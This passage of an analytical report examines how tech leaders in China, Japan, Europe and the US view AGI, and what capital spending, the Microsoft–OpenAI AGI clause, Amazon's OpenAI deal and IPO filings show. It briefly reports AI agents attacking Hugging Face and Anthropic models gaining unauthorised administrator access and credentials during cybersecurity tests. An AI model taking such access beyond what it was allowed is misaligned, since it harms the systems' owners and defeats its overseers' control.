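Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, has been much more doubtful. He told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away and complained that AI was improving too slowly. In April 2025 he told developers that chips and models were worth nothing without applications. A decade earlier, when Andrew Ng worked at Baidu, he treated the dangers of superhuman AI as equally remote. Baidu has used AI in its search engine, cloud services and driverless taxis, all of which can make money without AGI.

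Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, took AI seriously but did not hurry. In 2023 its chief executive, Pony Ma, compared the opportunity to the invention of electricity and said it hardly mattered who produced a light bulb a month earlier. In February 2025 Tencent added DeepSeek's R1 to WeChat's search, although it had its own models.

By 2026 even Tencent was discussing self-improvement, which its chief AI scientist called "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The remark makes self-improvement sound like ordinary engineering, much as Huang does. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That fits Zhang's 2025 comments quite well, but not Wu's speech.

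### State policy, chips and open weights

The Chinese government has mostly promoted applications. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI throughout the economy and society. Wu gave his speech on superintelligence a month later, so the policy evidently did not stop companies from naming a more ambitious goal. State funding doesn't explain which companies name such a goal either. Zhipu and Liang's company are both trying to build AGI, but Zhipu has taken investment from several city governments, while Liang told his investors that the government "won't give me a single cent".

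The chip shortage has affected what companies do more than what they predict. In 2024 Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He has since said he sees no ceiling to scaling language models. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips but gave larger internet companies more. Companies short of chips have to get more out of each one. Zhipu's agent, for example, was working around limited memory and slow connections between processors.

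DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish the weights of their leading models. Zhou writes that these models cost much less to use than comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much. Open weights help companies that want to build applications. Tencent, for example, could put R1 into WeChat without paying DeepSeek for a licence. They also put pressure on rivals. Robin Li had argued for closed models, but Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek's success. Li did not, however, adopt Liang's view of AGI.

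Open release is harder to reconcile with fear of AGI. ChinaTalk observes that Liang seems to assume AGI itself will be open. If he thought it as dangerous as Amodei does, he could hardly plan to let anyone download it. But his lack of worry may not be the reason for open release. A company that is behind can gain users by giving its models away, and may then have less reason to think about the risks.

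### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also says that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

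The change is that the warning appeared in Qiushi, which explains the Party's thinking to its own officials. In January the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, had carried a dialogue on superintelligence (彭 and 曾, 2026). In it Zeng Yi (曾毅), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush, but he was speaking as an individual scientist. In September AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were also preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described.

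Qing Yuan did not call for a slowdown. The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers faked recordings, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs, so the warning supports China's argument for international cooperation in which China has a large say. Still, Qing Yuan lists as a danger something Chinese companies are pursuing. Only two months earlier, Zhipu had told investors that it planned a self-improvement loop. If the government turned the warning into rules, that loop would be an obvious thing to regulate.

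### Masayoshi Son

In Japan, belief in the singularity comes mainly from Masayoshi Son, who founded SoftBank, an investment and telecommunications group, and still runs it. In June 2016 he dropped a plan to hand over to a successor, and told shareholders that the coming singularity was one reason. The next month SoftBank agreed to buy Arm, the British company whose chip designs are in nearly every smartphone, for £24 billion. In the announcement Son justified the price by the "internet of things", everyday objects with chips in them. In speeches he connected this to the singularity, saying that Arm's chips would be everywhere and would eventually be cleverer than people.

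His forecasts have become much more urgent:

| When | Forecast | Date implied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2017 | A chip with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years | 2047 |
| October 2024 | Superintelligence 10,000 times as clever as a person | 2035 |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence in two years | 2028 |

Over a little more than nine years, Son moved his predicted date 19 years earlier. His measures are too vague to compare closely, because an IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning.

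SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI, and Son described Arm and OpenAI as the core engines of its long-term plan (财闻, *孙正义豪赌AI！宣布全面转向“ASI时代”基础设施*, 2026). He called talk of a bubble "blasphemy against AI" (Tangermann, *Softbank CEO Who’s Invested $64 Billion in OpenAI*, 2026). At 68, he wants to stay in charge for another 10 to 15 years (Xinhua, *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*).

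Son held his belief for years before SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in 2024, so the investment cannot have caused it, though it may have affected the dates he predicts. Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* reports that he supported the two-year forecast by saying that AI was helping to design OpenAI's next models, which he had discussed with Altman. His forecast is therefore not independent of OpenAI's.

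Masayoshi Son's belief in superintelligence did not always determine what SoftBank bought and sold. SoftBank sold its stake in Nvidia in 2019, before the AI boom drove up demand for Nvidia's chips. In 2020 it agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia, partly for Nvidia shares, and kept Arm only because regulators opposed the deal. An investor who is sure that superintelligence is coming can still misjudge which companies will profit from it, or need cash before it arrives.

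In October 2026, Son also warned that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands (Constantin, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*). His warning concerns misuse, whereas Amodei and Hubinger also fear AI that nobody controls.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch worked at DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with two researchers from Meta. He did not adopt DeepMind's goal of building AGI. In April 2024 he told The New York Times that talk of AGI was about creating God, and added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI."

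Mistral sells access to its models, versions adapted to a customer's own data, and computing capacity. It also publishes the weights of many models, so companies and governments can run them on their own machines. It appeals to European customers mainly because they need not depend on an American supplier. In *Arthur Mensch, el ateo de la IA*, Sampedro (2026) writes that Mensch compares AI to electricity or water, which have to reach everyone. The comparison suits Mistral, which sells AI as a utility and would gain little by telling customers that a single system will soon outdo all others.

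Mensch did not join the calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that Mistral would not slow down and that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence". OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, which gives the charge some support. But the attack is also evidence that the technology is dangerous, and companies can be right about that danger even if they are careless.

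Mensch's ambitions, however, had moved closer to those of the companies he criticises. In October he claimed that Mistral was only months behind them and would soon be able to match OpenAI's mathematical results (Rakt, 2026, *Adieu ChatGPT et Claude*). He was still playing down apocalyptic risks. Later that month he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He evidently thinks having the most capable models matters a great deal. If Mistral does match those results, Mensch will be selling the kind of system that Clark counted as evidence of a singularity, and the two will disagree about its significance rather than its capabilities.

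### National and other differences

Technology leaders disagree over whether to aim for AGI even within the same country. Liang and Robin Li answer to the same government and face the same chip controls, but Liang organised his company around AGI while Li told developers to build applications. In Europe, DeepMind's founders in London set out to build general AI, while a former DeepMind researcher in Paris dismissed the idea as religion. A company's founders and existing business predict its position much better than its nationality does.

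The clearest national difference is who warns of catastrophe. In the United States, the heads of leading AI companies give such warnings, while President Trump rejected their calls for more regulation. In China, the most prominent warnings have come from scientists and a Party journal. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, looked for Chinese counterparts to American executives' long essays on AI risk and concluded that there were none. Tang is a partial exception. Chinese executives may worry less, or may prefer to let the government speak first on a question of national security.

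Other apparent national differences may depend on who is ahead. Chinese companies publish their best models and have not joined the American calls for a slowdown, but Mistral also publishes weights and refuses to slow down, and Meta has done both. All of them have been trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would hurt them more than the leaders, regardless of country. Until a Chinese or European company takes the lead, nobody can know whether its attitude would change.

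## What companies' spending, contracts and plans show

A company that expects AGI within a few years has reason to invest, sign contracts and plan differently from one that doesn't. But nearly all the large technology companies are spending heavily on AI, whatever their leaders say about AGI, so the amount a company spends is weak evidence of its timeline. Some contracts and plans are better evidence because they depend on when AI reaches a particular milestone.

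### Capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The table counts purchases of property and equipment in the companies' annual accounts for 2025, the latest financial year that all five have reported. It excludes leased equipment, which would add a good deal to Microsoft's total. Amazon's total includes warehouses.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Share of revenue | What its leaders expect |
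| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About $130 billion | 18% | No clear view on AGI |
| Alphabet (Google) | $91 billion | 23% | AGI around 2030, according to Hassabis |
| Meta | $70 billion | 35% | Superintelligence is in sight |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | 23% | AGI plausible within three to ten years of 2024 |
| Apple | $13 billion | 3% | No clear view on AGI |

Amazon and Apple have both avoided taking a position on AGI, yet Amazon spent ten times as much as Apple. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, according to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*. The obvious reason for the difference is that Amazon rents out computers and Apple sells devices. Meta's spending better matches what its leader, Mark Zuckerberg, says. Meta spent the largest share of its revenue, although it has no cloud business that could rent out what it builds. But it also uses AI to choose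 which posts and advertisements people see, and this was profitable long before Zuckerberg mentioned superintelligence.

The companies with the boldest forecasts hardly appear in these figures because they rent most of their computing power. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion and adds that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A company can therefore commit heavily to AI before spending much.

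Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. Without further growth, Anthropic would need about eleven years of revenue to cover its $750 billion in commitments, so they make sense only if revenue grows a great deal. Anthropic told investors that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage quickly. Missing certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others. Anthropic's commitments are stronger evidence than Amazon's spending that a company believes its own forecasts, because Amazon can fall back on its shops and existing cloud customers if it overbuilds. But Anthropic's forecast could simply be that many more businesses will pay for Claude.

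A company may also spend less than its expectations would suggest. In February 2026 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could not buy as much computing power as its most optimistic forecasts implied, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt it. A richer company could safely buy more, even with a longer timeline.

### Why building can pay at 10%

Suppose building data centres costs a company 100, and missing a transformative technology would cost it 1,000. If the technology arrives with probability *p*, a company that doesn't build loses 1,000*p* on average, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 10%. Companies that put the probability at 12% and at 95% will therefore both build, and an observer can't tell from the construction alone which estimate a company holds.

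The threshold depends heavily on what else the company could do:

| Situation | Building pays if the probability is above |
| --- | --- |
| The basic example | 10% |
| If the technology never arrives, the data centres are still worth 60 for ordinary work | About 4% |
| A company without data centres can rent a rival's AI, so it loses only 200 | 50% |

Several executives reason this way. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". In September 2025 Zuckerberg admitted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought it riskier to build for superintelligence in five years and find that it was possible in three. The next month he told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power in its main business (the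 second case in the table).

Nadella saw an opportunity in other companies' optimism. In his February 2025 interview with Patel, he predicted that the industry would build too much computing capacity and looked forward to leasing some of it in 2027 and 2028, when it would be cheaper. Microsoft was also building a lot of its own at the time.

IBM's Krishna reckoned that the chips need replacing after about five years, so a chip bought now helps only if the demand comes within that time. A company that buys tens of billions of dollars' worth must therefore think there is at least a serious chance of a large payoff fairly soon. That payoff need not be AGI, however, and the land, buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips. A larger investment is also some evidence of greater confidence, though a company with more customers waiting should build more too.

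Using investment as evidence for a forecast can also be circular. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal for forecasters, but they also list reflexivity, in which forecasts shape what they predict, among the limitations of current methods. For example, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son bases his forecast of superintelligence partly on what he has heard from OpenAI. Anyone who counts SoftBank's investment in OpenAI as independent support for OpenAI's forecast is therefore partly counting OpenAI's opinion twice. The investment also pays for computing power, which may bring the forecast event forward, so the forecast could turn out right partly because investors believed it.

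### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

For almost seven years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause that gave AGI legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes to that clause through the companies' announcements.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI's non-profit board decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the more it was giving up by accepting this condition. Google had taken a similar risk when it let an ethics board control any AGI that DeepMind created.

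OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was more specific. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

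The profit test could easily give a different answer from the charter's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. If OpenAI built a system that could do every office job, but three rivals had one too and competition drove prices down to the cost of electricity, the system would meet the charter's definition but might never earn $100 billion. A very popular chatbot that showed advertisements might earn that much over ten years, at $10 billion a year, without being able to do most jobs. The test measured whether investors could get their full return, which is only loosely related to how capable the AI is.

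In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models made after AGI. A declaration would still have ended other rights, as the table shows.

| Version | Who would have decided | What AGI would have changed for Microsoft |
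| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Loss of commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | A test of about $100 billion in potential profits | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, checked by an expert panel | An end to exclusive rights, to its share of OpenAI's revenue and, if before 2030, to its rights to confidential research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing |

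The October agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the contract had previously prohibited, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to stay within a limit on computing power. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team the following month. Because of the earlier prohibition, Microsoft's modesty about AGI before the agreement is weak evidence of what its leaders thought.

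In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. On 27 April they removed most of the definition's remaining effects on their contract. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, and these payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes those words to mean that the AGI clause no longer has any effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

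If OpenAI built AGI in March 2028 and the panel verified it, the October 2025 terms would have ended the revenue payments then. Under the April 2026 terms, the payments would continue for up to another two years and nine months. Microsoft gained protection against early AGI, and OpenAI gained a cap on the payments and the freedom to sell elsewhere. The change might mean that both companies had begun to think AGI before 2030 was likely enough to plan for. They might equally have wanted to avoid a lawsuit over a term nobody could define, especially since the clause gave each of them a financial interest in the definition.

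### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The Verge and others speculated that part of the money depended on OpenAI achieving AGI. The contract includes a milestone but does not show what it is.

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors that includes most of the contract, describes $15 billion due on 31 March and a separate commitment of $35 billion. Amazon could pay the $35 billion at any time, but had to pay it once OpenAI either met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States. If neither happened by the end of 2028, the commitment would lapse. The contract calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies blacked out the definition.

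GeekWire reports that Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and takes this as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. The statement rules out a clause like the one that would have ended Microsoft's rights when AGI was reached, but it doesn't strictly rule out a payment that starts at that point, which is what the speculation was about.

The question soon mattered less. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reported from a later filing that Amazon had paid everything by the beginning of August, although OpenAI had not listed. Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June, without naming any milestone. The contract generally required it to buy all the remaining shares at once after a Mandatory Funding Event, so it may well have paid the $13.7 billion by choice. However,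 the contract also allowed a partial purchase if the law permitted only that.

Amazon also had an ordinary business reason to invest. On the same day, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion agreement, and to use many of Amazon's own chips. Amazon's obligation to invest the $35 billion would end if the cloud agreement's companion contract ended. Amazon had also invested in Anthropic, so it stands to gain if either company grows. It could have made both investments without a view on when AGI will arrive.

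### Planning for AI that does research

OpenAI's plan to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 is harder to explain without a short timeline. Even Altman's nearer target, a research "intern," was to run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. He wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal, but that the public should know about it because its effects could be so large.

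OpenAI plans to use a lot of its scarce computing power on an automated researcher instead of selling that power to customers. A product company could justify a better coding assistant by the money it would bring in next year, but an automated researcher is mainly useful to a company that wants to build its next model faster. OpenAI's choice therefore makes sense only if it thinks the research loop has a fair chance of working within a few years. The goal alone is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects, because companies often choose goals they expect to miss, and this one also excites investors.

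Anthropic told prospective shareholders something similar. Mowshowitz, who read its prospectus closely, concludes that its core business plan is to "close the loop" by getting AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Five weeks later Amodei proposed a law to limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. The plan and the proposal are compatible, because a limit on every company would not make Anthropic fall behind, but together they suggest that it will keep trying until such a limit exists. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from admitting outside evaluators, but it then delayed its next training run by at least six weeks.

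### Apple rents and Stripe buys

Apple chose to base its AI models on a competitor's. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's own, including those behind a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of Apple's capital spending in 2025 and roughly a ninetieth of Alphabet's.

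This fits the third case in the break-even table. If Apple can always rent a good model, it loses much less by not building one, and it needs to be far more confident before building one makes sense. The plan depends on someone continuing to rent out the best models. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might worry that the winner would keep its best system for itself, or use it to make a better phone. Apple evidently considers this risk acceptable. Its leaders may think superintelligence is far away, or that several companies will have it and compete to sell it, but the agreement doesn't show which.

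Stripe went further than any of these companies in connecting its conduct to the singularity. In its August investor letter, Stripe dated the start of the singularity to 1 January and added that "we have since been operating on that basis", as quoted in TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026). The letter came out alongside the news that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets customers switch between AI models. One report put the price at $7.5 billion, while Primack and Lawler put it at more than $8 billion, mostly in Stripe's own shares.

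The purchase is large, worth about 5% of Stripe's February valuation of $159 billion. But it would also make sense without a singularity. Stripe already sold a service for billing customers by how much AI they use, and 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of fifty leading AI start-ups used its platform. Buying OpenRouter is also a bet that many models will keep competing. If one company's AI began improving itself and far surpassed all the others, customers would have little reason to switch between models. The deal therefore fits Stripe's mild definition of the singularity, a turning point in business trends, much better than Good's.

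Stripe also argued that staying private was the best structure for such a period, because it could make acquisitions and long-term investments without diluting its shareholders. It had already been putting off a listing for years, so the singularity was an additional reason to stay private. Anthropic and SpaceX, whose leaders also expect rapid change, decided to sell shares to the public in the same year. The main difference is probably that they need more money. Stripe's free cash flow had grown by 43% in a year, and it doesn't have to train frontier models.

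In the letter, Stripe also looked forward to a "quadrillion-dollar world". The world economy produces somewhat less than $120 trillion a year, so it would have to grow to eight or nine times its current size. That would take about seventy years at 3% a year, and a little over twenty at the 10% that Nadella proposed as a test of AGI. Stripe and the investment firm Advent were also trying to buy PayPal, an older payments company, which is an ordinary plan for a payments business at either growth rate.

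### What companies tell prospective shareholders

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, usually on Form S-1. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. American law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but that protection doesn't cover a company's first public offering. An S-1 is therefore better evidence than a podcast of which claims a company is willing to defend.

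Statements of fact about the business are stronger evidence than the document's warnings about what "could" happen, because the legal pressure on the two differs. A company can lose in court for exaggerating its prospects, but it risks very little by listing an unlikely danger. Wang (2026) explains in a Reuters article that companies must list the risks to their business, and that doing so also shields them from liability.

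In its S-1, filed on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. The risk section is about 70,000 words long, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's S-1.

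Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger, since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and otherwise tried to sound like a normal company. They were making different comparisons. The filing is extraordinary compared with those of other companies, but Nolan quotes Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and "could" is a very mild word for that because it would be equally accurate if the chance were one in ten thousand.

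Anthropic's factual statements are more useful. According to Nolan, the company disclosed that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. It also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to get administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

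These statements support part of what Amodei says in public. AI does contribute to AI research at Anthropic, and the company was prepared to tell investors so even though it could be sued if that were false. The statements don't show how much AI speeds up the research. If AI writes 90% of the code but people still spend most of their time waiting for experiments, the next model may arrive only slightly sooner. Anthropic also warned investors that if the models doing its research are misaligned, they could undermine the safety work or introduce faults into the training of their successors.

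SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It filed to go public before Anthropic did and listed on 12 June, raising $75 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), it told investors that the markets open to it were worth $28.5 trillion and that AI accounted for 93% of that. An AI market of $26.5 trillion would be almost as large as the American economy. Companies and consumers could hardly spend that much on AI unless it did a large part of the world's paid work, so the figure implies something close to transformative AI. But the figure is for what SpaceX and its rivals could sell if every possible customer bought, and it comes with no date. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) cautions that such estimates may prove inaccurate.

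Musk had also been promoting data centres in orbit as the next step for AI. In its filing, SpaceX told investors that these rely on unproven technology and may never become commercially viable. Wang found this far more cautious than Musk's public statements in the preceding weeks. Some of the gap is normal, because lawyers write risk factors, but someone who heard only Musk would not have learned that his company thought the plan might fail.

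According to techyes, SpaceX directed about 60% of its capital spending in 2025, or some $20 billion, to xAI. This widely repeated figure from the filing mainly shows how much xAI was spending, because SpaceX did not own xAI in 2025 and later recalculated its accounts as though the companies had already been combined. The filing may also be incomplete, despite the legal liability it carries. An investor group, SOC Investment Group, complained that SpaceX had failed to mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

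OpenAI confidentially submitted an S-1 in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By late October, people expected a listing in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). While the filing remains confidential, the public cannot compare OpenAI's formal account of AGI with Altman's remarks about the singularity.

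OpenAI did, however, give investors an unusual written warning while it still capped their returns. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. It dropped the cap in 2025. Amazon's 2026 contract sets out prices, guarantees and remedies in the usual detail. Investors would want those protections in case AGI came late or never, so the contract does not show that they had stopped expecting AGI.

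## Do commercial incentives explain the differences?

Perhaps company leaders disagree only because of money, and they say whatever raises their income, attracts funding or helps them avoid regulation. For example, OpenAI needs investors and its chief executive says the singularity has begun, while Apple sells phones and its leaders hardly mention AGI.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argues that predictions that AGI is near keep investors paying for more computing power. It says warnings of human extinction have a similar effect, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful. Both points could be right. But if promises and warnings both count as sales talk, and silence counts as reassuring customers, then nothing leaders say or leave unsaid could count against the commercial explanation. A fair test has to start from each company's business and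 work out what its leaders should say if the explanation is right.

### Predictions for twelve companies

If leaders say what pays, a company's main business should predict how soon they expect very capable AI:

- Model developers that need outside capital should give short forecasts, because their investors are paying for profits that do not exist yet.
- Chip makers should give short forecasts, because customers who expect rapid progress order more chips.
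- Cloud providers should give them too, because customers who expect a lot from AI reserve more computing power.
- Sellers of business software should praise existing AI but doubt that it will soon upend the economy. A customer who expects superintelligence in two years has little reason to sign a five-year software contract.
- Device makers should avoid forecasts, because people buy phones for what they do now.

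Meta fits none of these groups. It earns its money from advertising, which does not require AGI, so we cannot predict its forecast from its commercial incentives.

The table uses the latest statements by each company's chief executive, or by Hassabis in Google's case. Words such as "AGI" and "singularity" have the meaning each speaker gives them. "Under way" and "within about five years" both count as short forecasts.

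| Company | Main business | Prediction | Latest attitude | Grade | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Models, with outside capital | Short | The singularity has begun | Under way | Yes |
| Anthropic | Models, with outside capital | Short | Powerful AI perhaps by 2027 | Within about five years | Yes |
| xAI | Models, with outside capital | Short | The singularity has begun | Under way | Yes |
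| Nvidia | Chips | Short | AGI is here | Under way | Yes |
| Google | Cloud | Short | AGI around 2030 | Within about five years | Yes |
| Alibaba | Cloud | Short | The present stage is AGI | Under way | Yes |
| Amazon | Cloud | Short | No clear view | Doubtful or no forecast | No |
| Microsoft | Business software | Doubtful | Not close to AGI in February 2026, and no date since | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes |
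| IBM | Business software | Doubtful | At most a 1% chance with current technology | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes |
| Stripe | Business software | Doubtful | The singularity has begun | Under way | No |
| Apple | Devices | Doubtful | No clear view | Doubtful or no forecast | Yes |
| Meta | Advertising | Doubtful | Superintelligence is in sight | Within about five years | No |

Predictions based on the companies' businesses were right for nine of the twelve. Guessing "short" for every company would have been right for eight, because eight have short forecasts. If those eight short forecasts were assigned to companies at random, the predictions based on their businesses would still get at least nine right about 15% of the time.

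The score depends heavily on judgement. Google earns most of its money from advertising, as Meta does, and Microsoft runs one of the largest clouds, so one could reasonably reverse the prediction for either. Huang says that AGI is here but denies that an explosion will follow, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu gives no date for superintelligence, so a stricter grader would mark both as doubtful. These four changes would lower the score to five. But Zuckerberg said that Meta needs an ambitious goal to hire the best researchers, and Stripe earns more when people feel optimistic enough to start companies. If those are the incentives that matter, the predictions for Meta and Stripe become correct and the original score rises to eleven. Anyone who writes such predictions in 2026 also knows what the executives have already said, and will find it hard not to interpret the incentives to match. The latest clear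 statements from Meta, Alibaba and IBM date from 2025.

Amazon is the hardest case to explain by commercial incentives. According to TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), a summary of a talk show, Amazon's cloud managers stress that they build to meet demand, not to speculate. A wish to reassure shareholders who worry about overspending doesn't easily explain this message, because Alibaba's shareholders had the same worry and heard a speech about superintelligence.

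The show's hosts placed technology leaders on two scales, how much they believed in AGI and how much their companies needed it. Altman and Amodei ranked high on both. The hosts also counted Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai as believers, but thought both men's other businesses would do well without AGI. Larry Ellison seemed to doubt AGI, even though his company, Oracle, was betting heavily on AI. These placements are only the hosts' impressions. Even where need and belief coincide, the belief may have come first, since someone who already expects AGI is more likely to found a company that cannot survive without it.

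### Lying, motivated belief and selective emphasis

Money could influence what leaders say in three ways. They might lie. They might talk themselves into believing something because it suits them. Or they might sincerely believe what they say but mention only the beliefs that help their business.

Lying is the easiest explanation to check, because a company's private records would contradict its public statements. OpenAI emails from 2015 to 2018 show that the founders expected AGI in private as well as in public.

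Motivated belief is much harder to detect, because the person repeats it in private too. In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Several company leaders thought otherwise and had a financial stake in it. Motivated belief would produce such a gap, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it less clear which group had misjudged. Nadella provides a smaller example. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the podcast 20VC in October 2026 that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale. The belief had suited Microsoft, which was helping to pay for ever larger models, but someone with no stake could have made the same mistake.

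Selective emphasis is common, and some leaders admit to it. Amodei explained in *Machines of Loving Grace* that he had mostly talked about risks until then, partly because companies that praise the benefits of AI can sound like propagandists. His view of the benefits had not changed when he wrote the essay about them.

Nadella's essay of 6 December 2026 is selective in another way. He called the debate over how to pace AI the right one to have, but spent most of the essay on costs. He took the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that each further search for information brings a smaller return, applied it to AI, and concluded that a company should ask how much intelligence a task is worth. For example, a small program that picks from a few set options in milliseconds can decide whether a request needs a large model. This is sensible advice that also describes what Microsoft sells, and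 it doesn't commit him to any view about superintelligence.

People under these three kinds of influence should behave differently when an incentive disappears. A liar can change his story at once. A motivated believer will probably change slowly, because he doesn't know why he believes what he does. Someone who is selective about what he discusses can move to a new topic without contradicting anything he said.

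### What happened when the AGI clause ended

The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is a better test of commercial incentives than the table because, while the clause was in force, OpenAI gained from a low bar for AGI and Microsoft from a high one. Directions on Microsoft (2025) explained in June 2025 that Microsoft had a lot at stake, because its Copilot assistants relied on its exclusive access to OpenAI's models.

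In April 2026 the two companies ended the clause's remaining effects. If the clause had been influencing what their leaders said, Altman should then have become more cautious about AGI and Nadella less dismissive of it.

| When | Altman | Nadella |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–February 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Companies' own AGI milestones are "nonsensical benchmark hacking" |
| October 2025, new terms | Agrees that the term has become "nonsensical", according to Nadella | The term has become "nonsensical" |
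| February 2026 | "We basically have built AGI", later withdrawn | Not "anywhere close to AGI" |
| 27 April 2026 | *The clause loses its effect* | *The clause loses its effect* |
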